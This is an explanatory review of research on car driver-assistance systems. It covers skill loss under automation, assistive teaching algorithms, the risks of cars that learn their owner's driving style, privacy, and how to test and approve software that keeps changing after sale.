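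The kind of work that the system hands back also matters. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) describes adaptive automation in cars as usually adjusting the amount of help to the driver's state and the traffic. A car that aimed to even out the driver's workload would take over when driving got hard and return control when it got easy, so the driver would practise on empty, straight roads and never on wet bends. Drivers seem to do the opposite when they decide for themselves. The study's 29 participants could use cruise control whenever they liked in a simulator, and they used it less in heavy traffic and roadworks.

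### Guiding forces on the wheel

Handing a task back is a form of traded control, whereas under shared control the operator never stops doing the task. The best-known version in cars is haptic shared control, where the system applies a gentle turning force to the steering wheel. The wheel stays mechanically connected to the front wheels, so the driver can feel which way the system is steering and either follow or push against it. A warning sound is not shared control, because the driver still does all the steering.

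In the debate that de Winter and colleagues wrote up, Abbink argues that cars should use shared control for as long as the driver is responsible for catching failures. A driver who constantly feels the system's forces learns what it can and cannot do, and staying involved should also slow the loss of skill. Abbink cites a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008) in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been steering with guiding forces stayed on the road, while those who had handed over the steering ran off it.

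De Winter answers that failures at such an unlucky moment are rare, and that shared control gives up much of what automation is good at. In one simulator study, guiding forces reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 cm to 7.4 cm. The same drivers also went faster with the forces (113 km/h against 106), which is behavioural adaptation. De Winter also uses a simulator experiment on emergency steering to estimate the number of crashes in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of them and towards a collision in the rest. Automation acting alone would crash 10 times. Drivers would crash 55 times with strong guiding forces and 228 times with weak ones, because they sometimes do not follow a correct manoeuvre.

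These figures support automatic emergency steering, but a car with that feature could still share the steering with the driver the rest of the time. Abbink accepts automatic braking and steering in the last moments before a crash. Drivers don't keep up their skill by practising those moments, so the disagreement that matters for deskilling is about ordinary driving.

De Winter's objection to guiding forces comes from research on how people learn movements. According to the guidance hypothesis, physically guiding a learner's movements does not help them learn and may hinder them. If a machine keeps correcting the learner's hands, the learner gets little chance to notice and correct their own errors, and may come to rely on the machine. De Winter suspects that the long-term effects of guiding forces could even be worse than those of traded control, because drivers would keep moving between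 cars whose steering feels different.

Neither side has measured how people drive after months of using either kind of control. De Winter calls the claim that shared control causes less deskilling "entirely speculative", and the suspicion that it causes more is no better supported. The small gain in lane keeping may be a good sign for skill, since it suggests that drivers with light guidance still do most of the steering, and they would do less with strong guidance.

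Petermeijer, the third participant, proposes traded control for simple settings where the car can give plenty of warning, and shared control for more complex ones where it may fail without notice. Petermeijer also warns that a driver could hold the wheel all day with their mind elsewhere. In a test-track study that compared both kinds of control with the same steering software, drivers preferred shared control when passing close to a parked car. With traded control, they had responded by taking over, which switched the automation off.

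### Help that leaves room for mistakes

If constant guidance hinders learning, an assistant could help only when a mistake would have serious consequences. Bragg and Brunskill's *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020) calls this "Learning-Compatible Performance Support" and presents an algorithm for it, Stochastic Q Bumpers.

The Q in the name is a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that a learner can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The algorithm compares the best action with the one the learner has chosen:

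gap = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, learner's action)

If the gap is below a threshold, the learner's action goes ahead. Above the threshold, the system may replace it with the best action, and is more likely to do so when the gap is larger. In a car, drifting 20 cm from the lane centre on an empty road would create only a tiny gap, so the driver would have to notice and correct it. If the car drifted towards a lorry, the gap would be large and the system would probably step in. Because chance decides whether the system steps in, a learner sometimes also experiences a fairly serious mistake.

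Bragg and Brunskill tested the method in several settings, including a complex flight control task. The method needs near-perfect values of Q for every action, which engineers can compute for a simple game but not easily for real traffic. It also assumes that the learner improves as a reinforcement-learning program does, which may not be true of people.

Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, tested Z-COACH, a system that chooses which skill a learner should practise. It draws on the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The 50 participants, mostly university students, drove a simulated lap of a Californian racetrack, first alone and then with help from a computer. The computer supplied 80 per cent of the steering, throttle and brake for 40 of them, and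 only 5 per cent for the other ten. The system identified the parts of the lap where help had improved their driving most, and which control mattered there.

To check the method, the team asked a professional racing coach to watch videos of 20 participants and rank the skills each should practise. For the participants who had received the strong assistance, the system agreed with the coach more than 90 per cent of the time. The coach put braking first for only two of the 20, which made high agreement easier to reach. But agreement fell when the system did not use the assisted laps, so those laps did add information.

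The computer then coached the learner for five minutes by giving them full control of the chosen skill, such as steering, while it kept supplying 80 per cent of the other two. The researchers randomly assigned 30 participants to this coaching or to five minutes of practice alone. When everyone drove unassisted afterwards, the coached drivers had cut their lap time by 29 seconds on average, compared with 11 for those who practised alone. The coached drivers also crossed the lane lines or left the track about 34 fewer times than at the start, compared with about 3 fewer for the others, and drove more smoothly. One coached driver reported struggling throughout the steering practice and then steering better in the test.

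### How Proximal State Nudging works

Z-COACH chose one skill for the whole practice session. Much of the same team later built a system that decides from moment to moment, described in *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). It steers learners towards situations in which they should learn most, then reduces its help.

The starting point is blended control, another form of shared control, in which a computer mixes the person's input with an expert program's:

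action = α × expert's action + (1 − α) × learner's action

The number α sets the strength of the assistance. Suppose a driver turns the wheel 20 degrees into a bend where the expert would turn it 10. With α at 0.8, the car steers as if the wheel had turned 12 degrees (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20) and takes the bend neatly. The driver may conclude that 20 degrees was right. With guiding forces, the driver would at least have felt the wheel resist.

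To decide where practice is worthwhile, the system estimates the "learnability" of each situation. This is the reward that the learner can expect from that point on with assistance, minus the reward they can expect without it:

learnability(s) = E[reward from s with assistance] − E[reward from s without assistance]

The symbol E stands for an average over many possible continuations. Some invented scores for a racing lap show how this works.

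| Situation | Expected score with help | Expected score alone | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a straight, well placed | 95 | 94 | 1 |
| Entering a bend slightly wide | 85 | 55 | 30 |
| Already spinning towards a barrier | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The straight and the spin both score low, because the straight is too easy to teach anything and the spin is impossible to recover from. The system then rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

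This quantity measures how much the help improves the outcome, and the method assumes that people learn most where that improvement is largest. The assumption could fail when the assistance is very strong. An expert program that supplies 80 per cent of the control might rescue a beginner from a situation far beyond their ability, which would make that situation look highly learnable. Z-COACH used a similar comparison, and the racing coach's agreement with it is some evidence that the assumption holds for beginners on a racetrack.

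Next the system plans a short way ahead. It generates several possible paths from the current situation and gives each one a score:

score = w₁ × average learnability along the path + w₂ × reward for the task

The system takes the first action of the best path and then plans again. Srivastava and colleagues set the weights on learnability and reward to 0.5 each. If a safe, tidy line through a bend has an average learnability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, it scores 0.55. A wider line with a learnability of 0.7 and a reward of 0.6 scores 0.65, so the system would guide the driver onto the wider line. If the learnability weight, w₁, were zero, the system would choose the tidy line.

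Finally, the assistance tapers where learnability is high:

α′ = α × (1 − learnability)

With α at 0.8, the assistance is 0.72 when learnability is 0.1 and falls to 0.2 when learnability is 0.75. The driver therefore gets a lot of help on the way to a bend that is useful for learning, but must do most of the driving in the bend itself. The assistance drops there because, as in the problem of the 20-degree turn, people can learn from a result only if they can tell that they caused it.

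Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on simulated students, programs that were learning to land a spacecraft in a simple video game. After 300 practice runs, students trained with Proximal State Nudging landed better unaided than those trained with plain blending, with Bragg and Brunskill's method or with no help. They also crashed much less during practice than the students without help. The test was fair to Bragg and Brunskill's method, because the students were exactly the kind of learner it assumes.

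### Thirty people racing and thirty parking

The team then ran two driving-simulator experiments with 30 people each. In both, a third of the participants practised with Proximal State Nudging, a third with plain blending at α = 0.8, and a third without assistance. Everyone drove unassisted before and after practice, and their gain was the change in performance.

The racers drove two laps, practised for two and then drove two more, with up to three minutes for each. The parkers made two attempts at parallel parking in a 13-metre gap, practised four times, and then made two attempts from the usual starting angle and two from a new one. The table compares the group that used Proximal State Nudging with the others.

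| Measure | Against plain blending | Against practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: gain in lap time | About 5 times as large | Smaller |
| Racing: gain in similarity to an expert's lap | Larger, but could be chance | Larger |
| Racing: gain in smoothness | Larger, but could be chance | Larger |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Low in both groups | Fewer than half as many |
| Parking: gains from the usual angle | Larger, but weak evidence | Larger, but weak evidence |
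| Parking: gains from a new angle | Up to 7 times as large | Larger |
| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Fewer than 60% as many |

Drivers who trained with plain blending improved little once they drove on their own, as the guidance hypothesis predicts. This result applies to blending, in which the driver cannot feel the correction, and guiding forces on the wheel might do better. The multiples of five and seven need some care, because when one group barely improves, even a modest gain in another is many times larger.

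The comparison with practising alone is closer. Participants were told to complete the lap as quickly as possible, and those who practised without help improved their lap times most. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that this group concentrated on speed and neglected smooth control. They may also have gained more from controlling the car by themselves for two laps. However, they had more collisions, which are harmless in a simulator. On a real road, a smoother driver who crashes half as often while learning would be better, even if a few seconds slower.

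In the Z-COACH trial, on the same simulated track, coached drivers improved their lap times more than those who practised alone. The groups were small, and the coaching differed from that in the other trial: Z-COACH gave people complete control of one skill. The two trials leave it unclear whether assistance improves speed more than practising alone does, but assistance produced smoother driving in both.

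The parking experiment was a simpler test of the method than its description suggests. The researchers set the task reward to a constant, so learnability alone decided where the system would guide the driver before the final manoeuvre. They had estimated learnability beforehand, and the spot directly in front of the gap scored highest, so the system probably guided everyone to much the same place. Telling every learner to start from that spot might have worked as well. A group given that instruction would have been a useful comparison. The large gain from the new angle is still encouraging, because it suggests that people learned something about parking in general. One participant said they now understood better where to turn the wheel.

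### From beginners to experienced drivers

The full algorithm updates its estimate of learnability as the person improves, but the experiments with people kept the estimate fixed because each session lasted only about an hour. The team based the estimate on other novices' driving, using 50 recorded drives for racing and 272 parking attempts by 17 drivers. The system therefore responded to the car's position and speed but did not adapt to the individual. As next steps, Srivastava and colleagues propose updating the estimate during use and running longer studies of retention.

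The participants, mostly university students, took the unassisted test on the same visit as the practice, which is too soon to show whether the skill lasted. A second test a week later would have been easy to add for students on campus.

The paper presents the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but its experiments tested people who were acquiring a skill. The results are therefore evidence about novices who start with automation. They are quite hopeful, since learners with the right assistance gained more skill than those with ordinary blending and crashed less than those with no assistance.

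The formulas give a different result for an experienced driver. Someone who has driven for 20 years does about as well alone as with help, so learnability is close to zero almost everywhere. The assistance then stays near its full strength, because the system treats the driver's competence as a sign that there is nothing to learn. It would start handing control back only after the driver had become noticeably worse without help, which is too late to maintain the skill.

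A version for experienced drivers would need a different signal, such as the time since the driver last steered through a fast bend unaided. It could then reduce its help on the next suitable bend in good conditions, as an airline might schedule a manual approach for a pilot. This would combine the tapering of Proximal State Nudging with the regular handbacks of the 1990s experiments. Testing it would require a long trial comparing cars that return control to the driver on some bends with cars that steer throughout. Deskilling research has always lacked long trials.

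## The trade-offs of personalisation

A driver whose car handed back control on bends for practice would have to accept some extra work. Personalisation usually aims for the opposite, a car that suits its driver so well that the driver does not intervene. This has drawbacks for the driver and for people who never chose the car's settings.

### Whose style the car should copy

Many engineers assume that people want to be driven the way they drive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *STAGE* that anyone using an automated car would expect its style to closely resemble their own habits. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with 15 students, who drove a 9.6-mile route in a simple simulator and returned on a later day to ride through parts of it as passengers. The simulated car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive,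 copied from another participant, and copied from the passenger. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that people would not recognise their own driving.

On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. The difference was significant on only two of the four test tasks, and six of the 15 participants apparently never preferred another style to their own. When changing lanes around a slowing car, several had left more room than even the defensive car did. One of them, riding through a replay of their own driving, thought the car had left "more than I would have probably".

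People in Basu and colleagues' study mostly preferred whichever driving style they believed to be their own (a correlation of 0.86), but that belief matched their actual driving only loosely (0.40). On each task, between 46 and 67 per cent failed to identify their own style. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives as they think they drive. It is also possible that people tend to claim a ride as their own because they enjoy it, which would produce the same correlation. Either way, recordings of manual driving are a poor guide to what someone wants as a passenger. A cruise control that learns only while its owner drives by hand, as Kia's does, could copy a style the owner does not want when the car is driving.

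In another study, *Should my car drive as I do?*, Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016) recorded drivers overtaking in a simulator, then invited them back to choose between several automated styles. Most did choose their own style or a similar one, and nobody liked small safety margins or hard acceleration.

In *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, Ma and Zhang used a questionnaire to select 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers. Each rode in one simulated car, which drove either aggressively or defensively, and could take over by pressing a button. The car would not have crashed even if the driver never took over.

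| Driver | Car | Trust (1 to 7) | Felt safety (0 to 8) | Takeovers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 5.88 | 5.88 | 2.00 |
| Aggressive | Defensive | 5.00 | 5.88 | 2.75 |
| Defensive | Aggressive | 4.75 | 3.88 | 3.00 |
| Defensive | Defensive | 6.13 | 7.00 | 1.00 |

Defensive drivers clearly did better with a defensive car. The aggressive drivers' preference for an aggressive car was too weak to be significant, and two of the eight aggressive drivers in the defensive car made more than half of that group's takeovers.

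These results conflict less with Basu's than they seem to, because Ma and Zhang sorted people by their own account of how they drive, and in Basu's experiment people's idea of their own style was what predicted their preference. The results of a study on a motorway near Stuttgart fall somewhere in between. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drive half a route as usual and the other half as they would want an automated car to drive, and the two halves hardly differed. They then rode in a cautious test car. Those whose own style was similar found it more comfortable than those who drove more boldly, but both groups felt equally safe. Only three of the 42 counted as aggressive drivers, so the study provides little evidence about the people for whom personalisation is riskiest.

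Most drivers, then, would probably teach a car to be fairly cautious, or at least be content with one that was. But the aggressive drivers in Ma and Zhang's table felt exactly as safe in the aggressive car as in the defensive one, although in one of the staged hazards the aggressive car left 2.5 seconds to a collision with the car ahead and the defensive one left 4.5. A system that learned from these drivers' sense of safety could not detect that difference.

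### Speeding and other habits worth forgetting

The aggressive car in that experiment averaged about 52 mph where the limit was 45. The learning methods do not prevent speeding. The Porsche algorithm's learned speeds could exceed the legal limit, and *Drive My Way* (2026) found that a personalised driving model drove faster and followed more closely when told to be aggressive.

Some cars already exceed speed limits on settings their owners choose. In October 2025 the American safety regulator asked Tesla about "Mad Max", a new driving profile that is faster than the others, and said the human at the wheel is responsible for obeying traffic law (Carrier Management, 2025). In July 2026 Tesla removed a setting that let owners cap how far above the limit the car would go, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*. The driver in that article was stopped a month later at 64 mph in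 a 45 mph zone and blamed the car. The European Transport Safety Council wants the EU to reject two of Tesla's speed functions and says one of them already breaches UN and EU rules (ETSC, 2026).

Unlike these settings, a learned profile can take effect without anyone choosing it. An owner who picks "Mad Max" knows roughly what they have asked for, but one who pressed the accelerator on the same road for two weeks, late for work each time, may not realise that the car now speeds there by itself.

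Drivers can also teach a car to break rules they do not know. The test car in Stuttgart overtook on the right only where German law allows this, but most participants wrongly thought that thick lane markings always permitted overtaking on the right. A system that treated such drivers' corrections as expert advice would learn the same mistake.

The usual answer is to let the car learn only within fixed bounds. Ma and Zhang recommend making a car slightly more aggressive or defensive while keeping every setting within a safe range, and the Riverside cruise control, which learned following gaps, had a minimum and maximum for each one. Bounds work well for speed and distance, where a single number can set the limit. They work less well for a habit such as not slowing for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, because the safe response depends on what the pedestrian does. Hu and colleagues confine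 their lane changes to a "safe" zone, but they derive it from the driver's takeovers, so it reflects what feels safe to that driver.

A bound also makes some users less satisfied. Someone who wants to drive 10 km/h over the limit will have to keep pressing the pedal. That seems acceptable, because the driver then decides each time whether to speed.

A smaller risk is that the car may drive in styles nobody enjoys while it learns what passengers like. This can happen when it lets them try different styles, asks which they prefer and uses the answer to choose what to try next. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of bad styles in simulation by guiding the choice of styles with a virtual passenger built from recordings of real drivers.

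### A car that keeps changing

Supervising a car requires knowing roughly what it is about to do. The operators Bainbridge described learned to predict a process by acting on it and seeing the result, which works only if the process stays the same.

A couple, Maria and Tom, might share a car that uses the Porsche algorithm with one profile. The car plans to take a certain bend at 70 km/h. Tom prefers 90 and uses the accelerator to hold that speed on Monday and Tuesday, so the plan rises to 80 and then 85. On Saturday Maria expects the car to take the bend at 70, but it enters at 85. She has a second or two to decide whether the speed is a mistake or something the car learned from Tom. Drivers in the Leeds simulator already waited to see whether the car would respond to a hazard, and Maria has one more reason to wait. If she brakes to 70, the plan falls to 77.5, and on Monday Tom finds the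 car too slow.

Separate profiles would solve most of this, provided that the car can identify the driver. If a friend borrowed the car with Tom's phone in it, the car would still take bends the way it does for Tom.

Even a sole owner can lose track of what the car has learned. Volunteers in the Porsche trial wanted the display to explain unexpected speeds. Schwager and colleagues say carmakers should tell customers explicitly that the system learns, because people may feel unsafe in a car whose behaviour they cannot explain. Many drivers might also like to approve changes first. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) surveyed 126 people, nearly all in Germany, and found that they generally wanted in-car assistants to have little autonomy. The average preferred level was 1.73 on the survey's scale for changing the driving mode and 2.77 for giving a weather update. The survey did not ask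 about gradual learning, and a car that asked permission for every bend would soon annoy drivers.

Personalisation can, however, make a car easier to predict, because a car that fits its driver is more likely to behave as the driver expects. In the Stuttgart study, the 26 people who named the test car's style among their preferred ones rated its overall strategy easier to understand than the other 16 did (4.31 against 4.00). The gap is small, and people may rate a car they like more generously. The benefit also depends on the driver's wishes being simple enough to predict. Basu's participants wanted different styles in different situations, so a car that fitted them perfectly would need many exceptions, which they would have to remember.

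Nobody appears to have measured how well drivers can predict a car that learns. Researchers could do so fairly easily by freezing a simulator just before a bend, asking drivers how fast the car will take it, and comparing those who have a learning system with those who have a fixed one.

### Fewer corrections and less practice

Engineers count a drop in interventions as success, and Ma and Zhang call takeovers caused by a mismatch in driving style "undesired". But for someone who uses assistance on most trips, interventions make up much of the manual driving they still do.

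In the Porsche trial, drivers had a foot on a pedal for 22 per cent of the time with the standard cruise control and 12 per cent with the adaptive one. At those rates, someone who uses cruise control for 200 hours a year would have a foot on a pedal for about 44 hours with the standard system and 24 with the adaptive one. If practice maintains skill, a system that removes 20 hours of it a year should make drivers lose skill faster. This is an inference from the retention experiments and the pilots' simulator flights, and no study has tested it on a car that learns.

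The lost practice may well be unimportant. Holding a car at 80 km/h instead of 70 on a straight road takes very little skill, and drivers of that cruise control still did all the steering. They also tended to intervene at the same few places, so they lost only a narrow kind of practice. Intervening in a fast bend, with the hands as well as the feet, would be more valuable practice.

How much people use the system probably matters more for their skills than how often they correct it. Hu and colleagues attribute drivers' reluctance to switch assistance on to the lack of personalisation, and they offer their method as a remedy. If they are right, someone who drives 250 hours a year and uses a standard system for only 40 per cent of that time, because it annoys them the rest of the time, might use a personalised one for 70 per cent. Their manual driving would fall from 150 hours to 75, a far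 larger loss of practice than the pedal presses they no longer make to correct the system.

Manufacturers should not keep a car irritating just to preserve its driver's skill. Each correction interrupts the driver, and a fed-up owner may learn to ignore the car's mistakes instead. It would be better to use the records of drivers' corrections to choose which bends to hand back for practice. To find out whether a car that learns from these corrections does erode its driver's skill, a manufacturer could switch learning on for a random half of willing owners and compare how the two groups drive unassisted a year later.

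### When silence counts as consent

A system that learns from corrections has to interpret the periods when its user doesn't correct it. Expert intervention learning, which sorts a drive into good and bad stretches, counts these periods as good. Hu's lane-change system treats its adaptation as complete once the driver stops taking over.

People stay silent for many reasons. Vasile and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which passengers squeezed a trigger to show discomfort, and not squeezing counted as comfort. Passengers squeezed it either all the way or not at all, so the researchers may have recorded mild discomfort as comfort. On the road, a driver may say nothing because they are distracted or no longer notice that the car is braking late.

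An invented example shows where this can lead. A car brakes behind slower traffic 100 times a week, and its software aims for about 10 interventions among them. If the driver steps in more often, the car brakes earlier the next week. If the driver steps in less often, it brakes a little later, since that saves time and leaves less room for others to cut in. Call a braking "late" if the driver would object to it when alert and in practice. The driver steps in only when watching the road and able to recognise the problem:

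interventions = late brakings × share of time watching × chance of recognising one

The car stops adjusting when this comes to 10, which means that

late brakings = 10 ÷ (share of time watching × chance of recognising one)

| Driver | Watching | Recognises late braking | Late brakings per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and in practice | 90% | 90% | 12 |
| Distracted a third of the time | 67% | 90% | 17 |
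| Distracted and out of practice | 67% | 50% | 30 |
| The same driver, now used to late braking | 67% | 25% | 60 |

The software records 10 interventions a week in every row, so by that measure all four drivers are equally content. The last row shows a feedback loop. A driver who sits through months of late braking may come to think it normal, much as the L3Pilot volunteers followed more closely after a car had done so for a few minutes. The car can then brake even later without the driver intervening more often.

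The example depends on software that goes further when the driver does not intervene. The Porsche algorithm instead repeats its last plan when the driver does nothing, and Hu's zone shrinks after takeovers. In those systems, a fault that an inattentive driver misses stays uncorrected but does not grow. There is no evidence that any car on sale behaves like the one in the example. An out-of-practice driver might also become nervous and intervene more, as the defensive drivers did in Ma and Zhang's aggressive car, and the system would then become more cautious.

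A designer could reduce the problem by counting silence only when a camera shows the driver's eyes on the road. This would help with distracted drivers, but less with those who have lost the skill or who, like the people in Leeds, look at the hazard in good time and still wait. A fixed minimum margin is cruder but safer, because it stops the drift without any guess about what the driver is thinking.

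### People outside the car

The owner chooses the driving style, but that choice also affects everyone nearby. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, reports that a Belgian road-safety group tested Tesla's system around Brussels and found that it broke the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where this is forbidden.

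An extra 10 km/h in such a zone feels trivial to the driver. With a one-second reaction and hard braking (7 metres per second squared), a car at 30 km/h stops in about 13 metres. If the driver of a car at 40 km/h starts to react at the same point, the car is still doing nearly 35 km/h after 13 metres. A pedestrian standing there would be untouched in the first case and badly hurt or killed in the second.

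Caution can also delay other people. At 100 km/h, a motorway lane full of cars with two-second gaps carries about 1,670 cars an hour. If every car learned that its owner preferred three-second gaps, the lane would carry about 1,140, and a queue would form on a busy morning.

There is little direct evidence about how other drivers respond. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants who drove among human-driven and automated cars described the automated ones as aggressive or reckless. Of the thirteen people who explained how they had reacted to the other cars' behaviour, seven became more cautious, including one who let the automated cars go ahead, and five took the initiative. If people generally give way to pushy cars, the owner of one gets a quick, smooth trip with nothing to correct, and a learning system would treat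 the trip as a success. No published study appears to compare the crash records of cars that learn their driver's style with those of cars that do not.

One way to limit the harm is to personalise only what affects the occupants alone, such as how gently the car pulls away from a traffic light. The car's speed past a school and its distance from the car in front affect other people, so the limits on them should be tighter. Cornering is harder to classify, because taking a bend fast is usually a matter of comfort but can endanger a cyclist on the same bend.

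### The record behind the profile

A system that learns from a driver has to record what the driver does, and that record can be revealing. A profile tied to places, like Porsche's, shows where someone regularly drives and how far above the speed limit they like to go at each spot. Tesla's list of the speed cameras where an owner has twice cancelled the slowdown would interest an insurer.

Keeping the learning inside the car avoids sending this data anywhere. Hu and colleagues explain that earlier methods needed so much ordinary driving data that the car's own computer could not handle the training, so it was done on servers. Their method learns from takeovers, which are few, and needs an average of only 0.08 seconds of computation, which they consider light enough to run on board. The car still holds a profile of the driver, and a used-car buyer or a jealous partner could learn a lot from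 it, so owners need an easy way to delete it.

Carmakers also want to learn from the whole fleet, and federated learning lets them do this without collecting the raw recordings. The server sends every car the same model. Each car trains it on its own data and returns only the changes, which the server averages. If the shared model keeps a two-second gap and three owners' cars return changes of −0.5, 0 and +1.1 seconds, the average change is +0.2 seconds, so the next model keeps a gap of 2.2 seconds.

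The changes can also reveal how an owner drives, since −0.5 marks the first owner as a close follower. The cars can hide this by agreeing on random numbers that cancel out, say +7, −3 and −4, and each adding one to its change before sending it. The server then receives 6.5, −3 and −2.9. It can't work out a car's change from any one of these numbers, but they still add up to 0.6 and average 0.2.

A gap of 2.2 seconds suits none of the three owners well, so federated learning cannot replace a personal profile. It can improve the shared part of the system while each owner's adjustments stay in the car. Masking the changes can also hide unsafe behaviour in a single car. If one car had learned to follow at half a second, the server would receive only a slightly lower average, and the manufacturer would not know which owner to warn.

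## Testing and approving systems that change in use

Before a new car model goes on sale in Europe, its maker must explain to a government authority how the driver assistance works and submit a car for testing. Those tests cover one version of the software. If the car then learns from its owner, it may behave differently within a month, and two cars built on the same day may behave differently from each other. Nobody can road-test every variant, because testing even one requires driving an enormous distance.

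### How many miles a test needs

About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that their rate is lower. If R is the chance of completing one mile without a death, the chance of completing n miles is Rⁿ. After n such miles, the confidence C that the cars are at least as reliable as R is

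C = 1 − Rⁿ

Solving for the distance gives

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

With C at 95 per cent and R at 0.9999999891, n is about 275 million miles. The distance is roughly 3 divided by the rate. The table applies the formula to other kinds of harm and assumes 100 test cars running day and night at 25 mph.

| What the test has to show | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |
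| Fewer than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The last row uses a different formula, because estimating a rate that precisely takes about 96 deaths. The other rows assume a perfect record, which is a harsh test. Cars as safe as human drivers would kill about three people on average in 275 million miles, so they would have a 5 per cent chance of passing. Cars twice as safe would have about a 22 per cent chance.

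Customers collect miles much faster than test fleets. A million cars that each cover 10,000 miles a year with the assistance on would together drive 275 million miles in ten days, though other road users would share the risk of this testing. A profile adapted to one owner is tested only on that owner's miles, and at 10,000 a year it would take 27,500 years to reach the same total.

The formula also assumes that R stays the same. If the maker shortens the car's following distance after 275 million miles, the record describes the car as it was before the change. How much of the record still applies depends on what changed and what else the engineers know. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor agrees that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only mileage, when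 nobody would develop such a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand.

Earlier evidence helps. In an invented example, it leads engineers to believe that an update has a 90 per cent chance of leaving the death rate at 0.5 per 100 million miles and a 10 per cent chance of having made it worse. If "worse" means 20 times as deadly, about 8 million miles without a death would reduce that 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If it means twice as deadly, the same reduction would take about 150 million miles without a death. A limited release can therefore expose a disastrous update, but it will probably miss a moderately bad one.

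The safety record of a Level 2 car also depends on its drivers, who catch some of the car's mistakes. Even if the software doesn't change, it might do well with people who have steered by hand for 20 years and worse with the same people after they have left the steering to it for five.

### How new training can erase old abilities

A change can have effects far from the situation that prompted it. Suppose a cruise control calculates its following gap in seconds from two learned numbers:

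gap = a + b × rain

A car might set its gap to the vehicle ahead, in seconds, as a + b × rain, where rain is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. If a is 2 and b is 1, the car leaves two seconds in the dry and three in the wet. During a dry summer the owner keeps shortening the gap to 1.5 seconds, so the system lowers a to 1.5. On the first wet day of autumn the car leaves 2.5 seconds instead of three, although the owner never asked for a shorter gap in the rain.

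Neural networks store many abilities in the same set of numbers, called weights, and it is hard to tell which ability depends on which weight. Training on new examples can overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to other digits, then trained it only on adding two. Within a few rounds it could no longer do most of the sums it had learned. A car that keeps training on its owner's motorway commute risks losing its ability to respond to a child running out from behind a bus, because it may never encounter one on that route.

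Engineers can mix old examples into the new training, or they can make important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, did this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. λ sets how strongly to protect the old ability. One network trained this way on ten Atari games in turn retained much of what it had learned, but it scored below ten separate networks each trained on one game.

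Something may still be lost with either remedy, so engineers also have to rerun the old tests after every round of training. These tests find only the losses that someone thought to test for. The Porsche algorithm largely avoids the problem because it stores its corrections by location. This kind of simple memory can't generalise, but it is much easier to check.

### Keeping changes within what engineers have tested

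A maker can seek approval for a range of behaviour rather than one setting. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 assistance, contains a limit that would suit this. It comes from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the main international forum for vehicle rules. In the regulation's original version, a car's lane-keeping may normally produce at most 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, which is the speed squared divided by the radius of the bend. If the bend that Maria and Tom disagree about has a radius of 150 metres, the limit is 76 km/h. Tom would like 90, but the car could learn his preference only up to 76.

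Testing the car on the bend at 76 km/h covers lower speeds reasonably well, since slower is generally easier. Ranges are harder to test when the car learns several settings at once. Ten settings, each at its lowest or highest value, make 1,024 combinations, and the worst combination may use values between those extremes.

Engineers can also put a fixed safety layer over the learned part. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes an early form of the idea. A complex controller runs the system, and a simple, well-tested controller takes over when the system approaches a state from which the simple controller could no longer recover it. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the switch, but not everything the complex one might do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) applied a similar idea to learning programs, using a "shield"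 that blocked unsafe actions in several simulated tasks, including a simple driving one. Simulated tasks have exact rules and perfect information, so this is modest evidence for cars. If a car's safety layer relies on the same cameras as the learned part, it will also miss any pedestrian those cameras fail to pick up.

Level 2 cars already have something like a fixed layer. UN Regulation No 171 requires them to have automatic emergency braking and forbids the driver assistance system from switching it off. But emergency braking acts only when a crash is imminent, so it would not stop a car from learning to follow too closely.

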